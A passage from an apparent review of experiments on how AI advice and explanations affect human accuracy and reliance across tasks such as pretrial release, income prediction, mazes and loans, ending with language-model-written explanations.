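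| Task | Cases | People alone | AI alone | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | Like the training data | 60.9% | 68.4% | 7.5 |
| Pretrial release | Unlike it | 55.9% | 55.0% | −0.9 |
| COMPAS | Like the training data | 60.0% | 65.5% | 5.5 |
| COMPAS | Unlike it | 54.5% | 56.1% | 1.6 |
| Professions | Like the training data | 63.5% | 84.1% | 20.6 |
| Professions | Unlike it | 68.4% | 76.6% | 8.2 |

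On each task, three of the six groups saw the AI's predictions and explanations while they judged these cases. Seeing them raised accuracy for professions but made no significant difference for either set of defendants. As in the study by Alufaisan and colleagues, advice visibly improved decisions only where the AI was much more accurate than people.

Advice can help even when the model's lead over people is small. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen used the same Justice Department records and found a benefit. They asked 1,156 people to estimate the chance that a defendant would violate the terms of release, and 732 others to estimate the chance that a borrower on the website Lending Club would default. Each person judged 40 cases, giving estimates in steps of 10%, which Green and Chen scored with the squared-error formula. Showing people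 only the model's risk score closed 46% of the gap between unaided people and the model for pretrial release, and 68% for loans.

One likely reason the verdicts differ is that participants gave their answers in different forms. If advice lowers someone's estimate of the risk from 40% to 20% for a defendant who goes on to keep the terms of release, the squared-error score improves, but a yes-or-no answer would stay at "no". Liu and colleagues recorded only yes-or-no answers to the two reoffending tasks, so they could not have seen improvements of this kind.

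### What explanations added

Explanations had no measurable benefit over advice alone in the experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues. The groups with and without explanatory rules did not differ significantly on the census task (p = .28) or on COMPAS (p > .75), and people shown the rules followed the AI no more often. They may have paid the rules little attention, since the rules did not add meaningfully to the time they took. By comparison, people took an average of 1.6 seconds longer on a census profile than on a COMPAS profile, presumably because it contains more facts.

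In this case, the AI's accuracy cannot explain the contrast with Lai and Tan's hotel reviews, where shaded words raised agreement with right and wrong advice by about 14 points each. If rules had raised agreement equally on the census task, accuracy would have risen by nearly ten points (0.68 × 14), and a study of this size should have detected that. So the census participants did respond differently from Lai and Tan's. They had more practice, got feedback after every case and saw a different form of explanation, and any of these could be the reason.

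Alufaisan and colleagues suggest that explanations may help only when the material is highly intuitive. Earlier studies found gains with hotel reviews and photographs of food, while several studies using tables of facts found none. The studies that found gains also used simple two-option questions, but this is less likely to explain the gains, because the new study's questions were just as simple and explanations still did not help. Both of its tasks used tables of facts, so it does not test the idea about intuitive material.

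Seeing the rules may have made it harder for people to beat the AI. On COMPAS, ten of the 50 people who saw only predictions scored higher than the AI on their cases, compared with three of the 50 who also saw rules. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about 7% of the time, so this is weak evidence at best. On the census task, where the AI was much more accurate, only one person in 100 beat it.

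*Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) gives the clearest evidence that the effects of explanations depend on the task. It compared four forms of explanation, asking 782 people to predict reoffending and 561 to predict whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending. In the main experiment, each person judged 32 cases in a two-step design, and the model's confidence was high in some cases and low in others.

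One group on each task saw no explanation. The others saw one of these:

- feature importance, which shows how much the model depends on each input overall
- feature contribution, the usual feature-based explanation of a single prediction
- similar past cases
- a counterfactual

Wang and Yin judged each form of explanation by whether it helped people understand the model, recognise when it was uncertain, and calibrate their trust in it. An extended version with three experiments, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2022), reports that many explanations met none of these goals on the task people knew little about. On the more familiar task, feature contributions met more of the goals, even when the model was complex.

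Wang and Yin assessed trust calibration by dividing people's responses into appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust, which correspond to what Liu and colleagues call appropriate reliance, overreliance and underreliance. In a two-option task, appropriate trust is the same as final accuracy, so it too can rise simply because people follow a good AI more often.

The groups were also larger on the reoffending task, with about 156 people each compared with 112 on the tree task, assuming participants were split evenly within each task. An effect would have to be about 18% larger to be detected on the tree task, so explanations had a somewhat better chance of meeting a goal on the reoffending task. This difference is probably too small to explain the whole contrast. Still, the number of goals met does not show how much an explanation's effect differed between tasks.

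More importantly, the pilot measured how much people thought they knew. Lay people predict reoffending with only about 60% accuracy, so many of those who feel knowledgeable are mistaken. Feeling knowledgeable could still change how people use an explanation. If they see that a defendant's prior arrests raised the risk, they can compare this with their own beliefs, but they may have no beliefs about whether a soil type makes spruce more likely.

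That comparison can also mislead people. Before their main experiment, Liu and colleagues asked 15 people to think aloud as they judged cases. One participant saw that a violent offence lowered the predicted risk of violating release and thought it should raise it. The researchers suggest that people accused of serious crimes may behave more carefully because the consequences are worse. If so, the participant's intuition led them to reject a real pattern. The same 15 people were more confident when judging professions from biographies, which they felt gave them enough information.

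In Wang and Yin's comparison, the familiar task was also the one with a defendant's freedom at stake, so the effect of knowledge can't be separated from that of moral weight. Green and Chen offer a partial check, because their participants rated themselves about equally familiar with criminal justice (2.8 or 2.9 out of 5) and lending (2.7 or 2.9). Explanations did not improve accuracy on either task. We would expect this if perceived knowledge were the important difference, but also if explanations of that kind never helped.

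### When agreement is not trust

Alufaisan and colleagues report that people followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, and that the difference was larger on the census task. They take this as a sign that people could partly recognise bad predictions. But some of this difference would appear even if people never saw the AI's predictions. Someone who is right in 65% of two-option cases, whether or not the AI is right, will match 65% of its right answers and 35% of its wrong ones. The researchers could have used the groups without AI to estimate how much agreement to expect without advice, but they did not report that comparison.

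Liu and colleagues calculated agreement for all six groups, including the three that never saw the AI's predictions on the test cases, which makes the comparison possible. For both sets of defendants, people's answers matched the AI's about ten percentage points more often in cases like its training data than in unfamiliar ones. For professions, the difference was usually within two points, and agreement was mostly higher in the unfamiliar cases.

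The reasons seemed to differ too. People were less likely to agree with wrong predictions about unfamiliar defendants in the pretrial task, and more likely to agree with right predictions about unfamiliar biographies in the professions task. Liu and colleagues suggest that people can add to an AI's judgement by catching its obvious mistakes in a hard task and by not overruling it needlessly in an easier one.

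However, the results from people who did not see the AI's predictions suggest a simpler explanation. With the pretrial records, agreement dropped significantly in all six groups, including one that had no contact with the AI at any stage. People in that group cannot have been trusting the AI less, so their own judgements must have overlapped less with its predictions for young defendants, who were absent from its training data. On COMPAS, the drop was significant in all three groups that did not see predictions but in only one of the three that did.

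In the profession task, too, people who had no AI help agreed more often with the AI's right predictions when the biographies were short. They were more accurate on short biographies (68.4%) than on long ones (63.5%), so they would match right predictions more often. Liu and colleagues suggest that a short text leaves people unsure, so they turn to the AI, but that cannot explain the results for this group. The reversal between tasks is real, but it is therefore weak evidence that people's trust responds differently to unfamiliar cases. The profession task also had five options, so two people guessing at random would agree 20% of the time, compared with 50% when there are two options.

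In all three tasks, people with AI help came closer to the AI's accuracy on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones, but they never significantly exceeded it. The choice of cases probably exaggerated this effect, because people look better beside an AI on cases where it does unusually badly. The researchers picked the age limits and biography length that made the AI's accuracy drop most, then used whichever of five random samples showed the largest drop. In the full set of pretrial test cases, the AI was only 2.6 points less accurate for young defendants, but in the cases participants saw, the difference was about ten points.

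Green and Chen measured calibration differently, by testing whether the risk score influenced people more in cases where it turned out to be more accurate. When people saw explanations, this was true for loans (p = .006), but for pretrial release they relied on the score less when it was more accurate. The pretrial result can't be attributed to explanations, because people who saw only the score showed the same pattern. The loan result was the only success in ten tests (five ways of presenting the score on each of two tasks), and correcting for ten tests would raise its p-value to about .06.

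The measure may also pick up something other than an ability to spot errors. When a model's risk estimates match actual frequencies, its average squared-error score for cases with predicted risk r is:

average score = 1 − r × (1 − r)

This gives 0.91 when the predicted risk is 10% and 0.75 when it is 50%. People who accept low risk scores will therefore appear well calibrated, and people who resist them badly calibrated. Green and Chen's results do not rule out the possibility that participants were simply more willing to believe that a borrower would repay than that a defendant would cause no trouble.

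### Explanations that people can explore

Most explanations in these experiments are fixed displays. Liu and colleagues also built interactive ones, on the theory that people learn more when they can interact with an explanation. When judging defendants, participants could move a slider to change the person's age or prior arrests and see whether the prediction changed. When judging biographies, they could delete words. A table listed the weight of each feature or word. Other groups saw the prediction with coloured highlights on the features that mattered most.

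Interactive explanations did not make people significantly more accurate than highlights did on any of the three tasks, and did not stop them from accepting wrong advice. With the pretrial records, the group that had interactive explanations throughout agreed with wrong advice most often. People still found the AI's help more useful when it was interactive in the two tasks about defendants, but not in the one about professions. The groups with interactive explanations took 12 minutes to finish, compared with seven for the others.

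A possible reason for the lack of improvement is that the controls drew attention to the wrong features. Participants were asked afterwards which three features had influenced them most. For pretrial release, those who had used interactive explanations were more likely to name age and offence type, and less likely to name prior convictions, one of the three features most closely related to the outcome. On COMPAS, they more often named race and sex. Liu and colleagues worry that exploring a model in this way might reinforce people's biases, but they note that race was among the three most predictive features in the COMPAS data, so some participants may have correctly learned a pattern in the data.

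The study can compare one form of explanation with another, but it can't show whether explanations are better than no explanation, because everyone who saw a prediction during the test also saw highlights or an interactive display.

### The same ranking for defendants and borrowers

Green and Chen tested four alternatives to showing the risk score alone. One group also saw an explanation listing the facts that had notably raised or lowered the score. A second group received an answer form already filled in with the score. A third made its own estimate before seeing the score, and a fourth learned the outcome after each case.

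The five ways of presenting the score ranked almost the same on both tasks. The correlation between their benefits for pretrial release and for loans was 0.96. That is less impressive than it sounds, since there were only five points and the feedback group did much worse than the others on both tasks. Even so, the best and worst methods were the same:

| What people saw | Share of gap closed, pretrial release | Share of gap closed, loans |
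|---|---|---|
| Score only | 46% | 68% |
| Own estimate first, then score | 60% | 82% |
| Score, with outcome after each case | 1% | 33% |

These effects had the same direction across tasks but differed in size. A lender who used the pretrial result to predict the benefit of a score alone would have expected 46%, while the actual figure was 68%.

Green and Chen also found evidence of the same mechanism in both tasks. After people learned one outcome, which could only be yes or no, they began to give more extreme estimates. Predictions of 0% risk became 1.8 times as common after the first pretrial case and 2.8 times as common after the first loan. Such extreme estimates can lower scores under the study's formula. If the true risk is 30%, an estimate of 30% scores 0.79 on average, while an estimate of 0% scores 0.70. This shift would not lower scores in a study that asked only for yes-or-no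 answers, which may be why Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found no detectable effect of feedback on reoffending predictions. The harm from feedback may therefore extend to other tasks, but not to other ways of answering.

The group that answered first did well largely because seeing the model's scores for earlier cases had apparently taught its members to predict. Their first estimates, made before they saw the score for that case, were already better than those of people who never saw any scores (0.772 against 0.750 for pretrial release, and 0.799 against 0.757 for loans). This difference accounts for about 70% of the group's total improvement for pretrial release and 75% for loans. It is also a problem for two-step studies in general, which treat the first answer as what a person would have decided without AI. By the tenth case, that answer may already reflect some of the AI's influence.

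In the pretrial task, Green and Chen also hoped that explanations would stop people from counting a criminal record twice, as participants in *Disparate Interactions* seemed to do. But people who saw explanations still tended to raise the score for black defendants and lower it for white ones. The gap between these adjustments was smallest in the group that answered before seeing the score. The loan data contained no information on race, so the study could not test whether these results carry over to lending.

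### Three tasks with equally accurate AI

In the studies above, the AI was more accurate on some tasks than on others. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) removed that difference by selecting, for each task, AI models that were right in exactly 35 of the 50 cases (70%). Participants predicted income, reoffending, or whether one person at a speed-dating event would want to meet the other again. The 260 participants were recruited through a crowdsourcing site and worked in Japanese. They gave a first answer, then saw advice from one, three or five of the models.

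The study shows how reliance varies between tasks when the AI is equally good at each. When a single AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 54% of the time for income, 43% for dating and 33% for reoffending. The study can't show what explanations add, because every prediction came with one. GPT-4o wrote each explanation in ordinary language from the three features that had influenced the prediction most.

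Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the low figure for reoffending to its high stakes, and participants' comments support this. One wrote, "I couldn't let the AI take responsibility." But the researchers also reminded people in the reoffending task of its real-world significance, and they describe no such reminder for the other two tasks. The reminder may have caused some of the difference. People may also have felt less sure of themselves when guessing American incomes from 1994.

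A second opinion from another AI had a much more consistent effect. The table shows how often people who disagreed with the majority of three AIs switched to its answer:

| Task | All three AIs agreed | One AI dissented |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% |

A single dissenting AI roughly halved switching in every task, although the starting rates were very different. Switching less when an AI dissents is partly sensible, since a unanimous panel is more likely to be right. But when all three AIs were wrong, participants who had started with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time for income, 42% for reoffending and 32% for dating. With one dissenter, those figures rose to 60%, 75% and 65%.

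Three AIs led to more accurate decisions than one for income (73.7% against 70.6%) and for dating (a median of 68% against 64%). For reoffending, the number of AIs had no significant effect, perhaps because people there were less willing to switch, or because groups of fewer than 30 were too small to show it. Five AIs did no better than three on any task. The gain from three need not mean that people reasoned better, since the majority was probably better advice. If three AIs are each right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right in:

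0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4% of cases

These AIs learned from the same data, so they must have shared some errors, and their majority was probably less accurate than that.

Tsuchiya and Baba then gave the three AIs human faces, names and a conversational tone, and recruited 88 more people. This did not significantly change people's accuracy or their reliance on the AI in any task. But people in the dating task thought the AI more helpful for saving effort, and people in the income task felt more in control of their decisions. Interactive explanations had also changed opinions of the AI in ways that varied by task, without a significant effect on decisions.

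### What held and what changed

The table lists the main comparisons. "Held" includes cases where researchers found no significant effect on any task, although some of these studies could have missed small effects.

| Study | Tasks | What held | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alufaisan and colleagues | Reoffending, income | Rule-based explanations brought no significant gain over advice alone | Advice raised accuracy for income only, where the AI was more accurate |
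| Wang and Yin | Reoffending, forest cover | No consistent benefit from explanations across the two tasks | Feature contributions met more goals where people felt knowledgeable; many explanations met none where they did not |
| Liu and colleagues | Pretrial release, reoffending, professions | Interactive explanations did not improve accuracy; people with AI help came closer to the AI on unfamiliar cases | Agreement fell on unfamiliar defendants but not on unfamiliar biographies; interactive explanations felt more useful only for defendants |
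| Green and Chen | Pretrial release, loans | Explanations did not improve accuracy; answering first worked best and feedback worst | The score helped more for loans; with explanations, reliance followed the score's accuracy for loans but ran against it for pretrial release |
| Tsuchiya and Baba | Income, reoffending, dating | One dissenting AI roughly halved switching; human-like presentation did not affect accuracy | People switched to a single AI's answer most for income and least for reoffending; three AIs beat one for income and dating only |

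## How people reason with explanations

Participants' final answers can show that an explanation worked better on one task than on another, but not how people used it. To learn that, researchers have asked people to talk through their decisions, timed them, and hidden messages in explanations to see who reads them.

### Thinking aloud about incomes and biographies

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Chen, Liao and colleagues asked 26 people to think aloud as they made decisions. Half of them predicted whether people in 2018 US census data earned more than $50,000. The other half read online biographies and chose each person's profession from five options.

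Participants first judged 16 cases alone, then judged the same cases with AI advice while thinking aloud. Eight cases came with a feature-based explanation, either a bar chart or shaded words. The other eight came with the two most similar cases from the AI's training data, along with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each. The researchers deliberately included many cases the AI got wrong, so it was right in only ten of the 16 (62.5%).

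When participants overrode the AI, they drew on three kinds of intuition. The first was about the outcome, as when a participant who knew that truck drivers can earn a lot ignored a prediction that contradicted this. The second was about features, as when a participant noticed that the AI had picked up the word "university" but missed "adjunct". The third was about the AI's limitations. Participants grew suspicious when they saw that it had been wrong about similar cases or thought it might be biased.

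With examples, participants were right 71% of the time on both tasks, which beat both their own accuracy alone and the AI's. With feature-based explanations, they were right 61% of the time on income and 64% on biographies. The published counts, added up over both tasks, show where the difference arose:

| Explanation | AI advice | Decisions | Right alone | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-based | Right | 130 | 73% | 88% |
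| Example-based | Right | 130 | 68% | 88% |
| Feature-based | Wrong | 78 | 40% | 21% |
| Example-based | Wrong | 78 | 49% | 44% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that feature-based explanations increased overreliance. However, they compared decisions made with explanations to decisions people made alone, and nobody in the study saw the AI's prediction without an explanation, so the prediction itself may have caused some of the fall from 40% to 21%. The comparison between the two kinds of explanation is more reliable, although participants working alone had done somewhat better on the cases that later came with examples.

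Examples helped mainly by showing people when the AI had been wrong about both similar cases. This happened in 23 of the 78 decisions where the AI's advice was wrong, and in none of the 130 where it was right. People gave the right answer in 20 of those 23 decisions, but in only 14 of the other 55 where the advice was wrong.

The feature-based explanations also contained a warning when the weights for and against the prediction nearly balanced, which suggests that the AI was unsure. This happened in 41 of the 78 decisions with wrong advice and only 23 of the 130 with right advice. But people hardly used this warning. When the advice was wrong, they rejected it and found the right answer in 22% of the decisions where the weights nearly balanced and in 19% of the others. This fits the guess by Zhang and colleagues that people look at the longest bar instead of adding up both sides.

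On the income task, someone who rejected the AI's advice only when it had been wrong about both similar cases would have been right 75% of the time. Participants who saw similar cases came close to this, at 71%. Someone who rejected the advice only when the bars nearly balanced would have been right 69% of the time, but participants who saw the bars were well short of this, at 61%.

The comments suggest other reasons why examples worked better. Shaded words drew people's eyes away from the biography, and one participant said the shading made them "think less". Examples appeared beside the case, so people could form their own view first. With feature weights, but never with examples, some participants who had been right on their own rejected correct advice. They did so in six decisions, mostly because they disagreed with something in the explanation, such as the exact weight of a feature.

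Wang and Yin found the opposite ranking, with feature contributions ahead of examples. Chen and colleagues point out that Wang and Yin showed only past cases that the model had predicted correctly, so participants never saw it get a similar case wrong, which seems to have been the most important warning. A company could remove this warning by accident if it took its examples from the training data of a model that fits that data almost perfectly. The model would rarely be wrong about those examples, however often it was wrong about new cases.

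Chen and colleagues recruited participants through Twitter and a large technology company, and 42% of them called themselves experts in machine learning. Such people know that errors on similar cases are a bad sign, which a loan officer might not know. But they should also have been unusually good at reading the bar charts, and they still missed the warning in them.

The researchers expect examples to be most useful to people who know little about the subject, because they can notice the AI's past errors without that knowledge. The five participants who had done worst alone improved with examples, from 43.8% to 52.5%. But people picked for low scores tend to improve on a second attempt anyway.

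### Explanations that people barely read

Participants in Chen and colleagues' study had to look at the explanations in order to talk about them. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* describes a study in which participants didn't have to look. The researchers wanted to compare several ways of presenting the same feature-based explanation, and assumed that participants would read all of them in detail.

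Their analysis covers 283 online participants, who predicted whether Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out. They answered alone, saw advice from an AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases, and answered again. Later in the study, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation that told participants to choose the wrong answer. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% did not follow the instruction. Participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 45% of cases.

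The results suggest that participants were trying, although the researchers first thought they were not. Accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after participants received the advice, and the quickest final answers were, if anything, the most accurate. People were right 75% of the time when they answered in less than two seconds and 67% when they took more than 20, probably because they spent longer on harder cases.

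Participants took about half as long to give their final answer when the AI agreed with them. The hidden instruction was in the easiest case, where everyone who saw it had already chosen the AI's answer. The test therefore shows that people skip explanations of advice they already agree with, but it is weaker evidence of what they do when they disagree.

When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. Compared with no explanation, a bar chart multiplied the odds of switching by about five and a written description by about six and a half. Showing the same information as shading in the data table had no significant effect. Among people with no experience of AI, those given the written description switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73%) as when it was right (77%).

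These estimates are imprecise. The researchers tested the chart and the written description in a second round, after replacing the first round's simulated AI with a real model, and that change may account for some of the extra switching.

### Poor stand-ins for real decisions

Many studies of explanations ask participants to predict what the AI will answer, or to rate how much they trust it, instead of asking them to make decisions. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested both methods in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, using a simulated AI that judged from photographs whether a meal contained more than a certain percentage of fat. The AI was right 75% of the time. One kind of explanation showed four plates that the AI classed as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised.

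In one experiment, 183 people saw the true answer and the explanation, then predicted what the AI would decide. In another, 102 people judged meals themselves, and 65 of those people received advice and explanations.

| Measure | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at predicting the AI's answer | 64% | 64% |
| Stated trust after predicting the AI's answers (out of 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
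| Stated trust when judging meals (out of 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Correct judgements when the advice was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct judgements when the advice was wrong | 63% | 48% |

A designer who tested only how well people predict the AI's answers would have concluded that the two explanations worked equally well. People judging meals put more trust in the system that showed an ingredient list, so a designer who went by trust would have chosen that system, even though it left people much worse at catching the AI's errors. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

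The researchers think this is because people who have to predict the AI's answer must study its explanation, whereas people making a decision can choose how much attention to give it. A small follow-up supports this. Of 11 people who judged meals while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar plates, as people had in the prediction task. The researchers suspect that talking made them think harder. It may have done the same in Chen and colleagues' study, so examples might help less when people work in silence.

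This is a reason to be cautious about theories built on prediction tasks. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022), people who saw no explanation expected an AI to classify images correctly in 73% of trials, apparently because they found the images easy themselves. Explanations made people better at predicting the AI's mistakes and slightly worse at predicting its correct answers. *CoAX* (2026) models the strategies people use to predict an AI's output from tables of facts. Both studies show what people can learn from an explanation, but not whether they would bother to learn it while making their own decision.

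### Seeing results instead of reasons

People can also learn when to trust an AI by seeing how its predictions turn out. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) compared this kind of feedback with explanations in two experiments with 1,511 people. Participants estimated the chance that two people who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date, then revised their estimate after seeing the AI's. Some saw a bar chart of which features influenced the AI's predictions, either overall or for that couple. Some learned after each case what the couple had decided.

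Feedback on outcomes increased the weight people gave to the AI's advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Explanations had no reliable effect, but all four estimates of their effect were positive, between about 0.09 and 0.15 standard deviations, so a small increase is more likely than none.

Following the AI more closely did not make people much more accurate. Feedback reduced their errors by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and by a third as much in the second, where the reduction was not significant. Explanations had no measurable effect on errors. Feedback helped so little partly because it made people more erratic. The share of revisions that went beyond the AI's estimate rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3% to 7%.

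Green and Chen had also found that feedback led to more extreme estimates, but in their study it clearly hurt performance. The scoring may explain part of the difference. Ahn and colleagues measured the distance between the estimate and the outcome, which favours extreme answers. If the true chance is 30%, an estimate of 30% is off by 0.42 on average, and an estimate of 0% by only 0.30. Under Green and Chen's squared-error formula, the 30% estimate scores better.

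### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, offer a theory of why explanations often disappoint. They argue that an explanation helps a person and an AI do better together than either could alone only if it helps the person verify the AI's answer, and that showing how the AI reached the answer is not enough.

In the main example, an AI says that a maze has a way out. A person who sees only this answer must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. This check can confirm the AI's answer but can't refute it, because a different route may work even if the drawn one doesn't.

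Whether a reader can use an explanation to check an AI's answer depends on the question as well as the explanation's format. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that sentence in a reliable biography, the reader can confirm the answer at a glance. If it calls a film review positive and highlights the compliments, the reader still has to read the rest, because the reviewer may have been disappointed overall. No explanation can let a reader verify a prediction of reoffending, because the prediction is about the future.

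Where people can verify answers perfectly, even a poor AI is useful. They accept its answer when it is right and otherwise rely on themselves:

final accuracy = a + (1 − a) × h

Here a is the AI's accuracy and h is the person's accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that is right only 10% of the time and helps a person who is right 80% of the time. Together they reach 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%.

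As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where they judge that the explanation let people verify the AI's advice, people and AI together beat either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people and AI together also beat either alone when people saw the advice and confidence scores without an explanation.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. A stronger test would have people judge, before the experiment, whether each explanation allows verification. Researchers could also test new predictions from the theory. For example, suppose an AI says which of three exits from a maze is nearest. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the route to that exit will not help much, because another exit might be closer, but that drawing the shortest route to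 each exit will help.

Buçinca and colleagues' results fit the theory fairly well. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the pictures beside the meal showed the mistake. Explanations raised accuracy on that task from 68% to 74%, which was still no better than the AI alone.

Other results suggest that the theory is too strict. Chen and colleagues' participants predicted income better than the AI when they saw examples of two similar people, even though such examples don't let anyone verify what a third person earns. In the study by Behzad and colleagues, people slightly outperformed the AI when they saw its confidence score, which doesn't let them verify its prediction either. People can do better than the AI if they know roughly when it is unreliable and have a better basis for deciding in those cases.

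Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can sometimes expose an obvious flaw in the AI's reasoning, such as a lung diagnosis based on something outside the lungs. They expect this to be rare, partly because an AI can be wrong for plausible reasons. Some clinicians accepted an AI's pneumonia diagnoses that were based on bone density, which suggests that even an obvious flaw may go unnoticed.

### When checking is worth the effort

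People may not check an answer even when they can. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. On this view, explanations fail to reduce overreliance when reading them takes about as much work as doing the task.

Five experiments tested this with 731 online participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time, close to people's accuracy without it. In some conditions it also highlighted its route, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

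The highlighted route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side, but not in small and medium ones. Written directions ("left, up, right") were no better than the suggestion alone, presumably because following them was tedious. When the highlight turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. People also followed wrong advice less often when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

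In the last experiment, participants could choose to do the task with explanations or to do it without them for more pay. They gave up more pay for highlighted routes in medium mazes than in small ones, and more for highlighted routes than for written directions.

A simplified formula shows what the theory implies for other tasks:

expected gain from checking = (1 − a) × k × v

Here a is still the AI's accuracy, v is the value of a right answer, and k is the share of the AI's errors that checking would let the person correct. If the AI is right 80% of the time and checking lets the person correct every error, checking gains an average of 0.2 cents on a 1-cent maze and 10 cents on a 50-cent maze. On a reoffending task, k is close to zero, so raising the reward should have little effect. This is consistent with the experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, in which paying people for right answers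 had no detectable effect on how they used the advice.

Higher stakes should lead people to check AI advice more carefully only where checking can reveal whether the advice is right. Vasconcelos and colleagues do not claim that their results extend to high-stakes decisions or to tasks with uncertain answers. They also note that people cannot necessarily use explanations such as SHAP charts to verify a prediction, as they can with a route through a maze.

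Some evidence goes against the theory, which predicted a benefit in medium mazes that did not appear. The theory also suggests that people who enjoy effortful thinking should respond differently to explanations, but Vasconcelos and colleagues found no such difference in the largest mazes, and Cau and Spano found none in accuracy on loan decisions. Lack of effort is not the only problem, since participants in Chen and colleagues' study talked through bar charts and still accepted most of the wrong advice.

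### When the form suits the task

According to TheorizeIt's *Cognitive fit theory*, Iris Vessey proposed in 1991 that people perform better when the format of information matches the task. For example, a graph suits someone looking for a trend, and a table suits someone looking up an exact figure. When the format doesn't match the task, people have to convert the information in their heads before they can use it.

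For AI advice, the theory predicts that no one kind of explanation is best for every task. In two experiments with 293 and 323 people, Wang, Dai and Jin (2026, *Task-Driven Explanation Strategies*) found that example-based explanations improved performance on decision-making tasks, while feature-based explanations improved it on creative tasks. Two smaller experiments that recorded brain activity showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that examples made careful comparison less tiring and that features prompted new ideas.

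That result does not help much with choosing an explanation for a particular decision. Examples did not beat feature contributions when Wang and Yin's participants predicted reoffending, which suggests that examples do not suit decisions in general.

In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) used cognitive fit theory to analyse results from 27 articles. The type of explanation (feature-based, example-based or counterfactual) made no significant difference to performance. This is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems, because if examples suit some tasks and feature weights suit others, their advantages would tend to cancel out in an average over all tasks. A proper test would compare the same explanations on tasks that researchers had classified beforehand.

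How well a format fits the task may also affect speed more than accuracy. Bacic and Henry (2018), in *Task-Representation Fit's Impact on Cognitive Effort*, measured the mental effort of 68 people working on problems presented in different formats. A good fit reduced effort only on the more complex tasks, and effort affected people's speed but not their accuracy. If this holds for AI advice, a well-chosen format might help a loan officer decide faster but not more accurately.

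### What the accounts predict for new tasks

The three accounts agree about some tasks and disagree about others. Suppose one AI tells a lawyer that a contract allows early termination and quotes the clause, and another tells a sales manager that a customer will cancel a subscription and shows a chart of feature weights.

| Account | Contract | Customer |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | The quotation helps, because the lawyer can read the clause | The chart does not help, because nobody can check a future event |
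| Cost and benefit | The quotation helps with a long contract, but not much with one that fits on a page | The chart does not help, even if mistakes are expensive |
| Cognitive fit | The quotation helps, because it suits a question about wording | The chart may help less than similar past customers, if the manager judges by comparison |

The first two accounts predict different results for a one-page contract. They also differ when the AI finds no termination clause and so has nothing to quote, which leaves the lawyer to read the whole contract. Showing the manager similar past customers would test cognitive fit against strict verification, but the examples could help for another reason. In Chen and colleagues' study, examples helped largely because they revealed where the AI had already failed, and that kind of information has little place in any of the three accounts.

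*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes a way to look for such information before running a full experiment. Researchers first record people's decisions without explanations, then calculate how much an explanation could improve them. Applied to an earlier study in which people judged whether texts were positive or negative, the method showed that most of the explanations could add almost nothing, and these had not helped people in the study. In a study of deceptive texts, all three kinds of explanation improved people's decisions. The results of both studies were known before the method was applied. The method also measures what an ideal reader could gain from an explanation, which may be far more than real people gain, as the unused warning in Chen and colleagues' bar charts shows.

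## Explanations written in ordinary language by language models

Most of the experiments so far presented explanations as bars, shading, rules or past cases. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can explain its advice in sentences instead. People need no training to read these, unlike the bar charts whose warnings they missed in the income experiments.

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, separates plausibility, meaning how sensible an explanation seems to a reader, from faithfulness, meaning how closely it reflects what the model computed. A SHAP chart at least starts from the model's own calculations, but a language model can write a plausible reason for almost any answer, including a wrong one.

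### Income, reoffending and loans again

*From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the older results hold for written reasons by keeping the same tasks, predicting income and reoffending, and changing the form of the explanation. A conventional model made the predictions and was right 76% of the time on income and 62% on reoffending. GPT-4 saw each profile and the prediction, but not how the model had reached it, and wrote one reason for each feature. Some participants saw all the reasons at once, others saw them one at a time, and others saw none. Neither way of showing the reasons significantly improved participants' accuracy.

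The instructions to GPT-4 may partly explain this. GPT-4 was asked how each feature could support the prediction, and was told that the research was "aimed at enhancing human trust in AI system advice". Reasons that all support a prediction are little help when the prediction is wrong.

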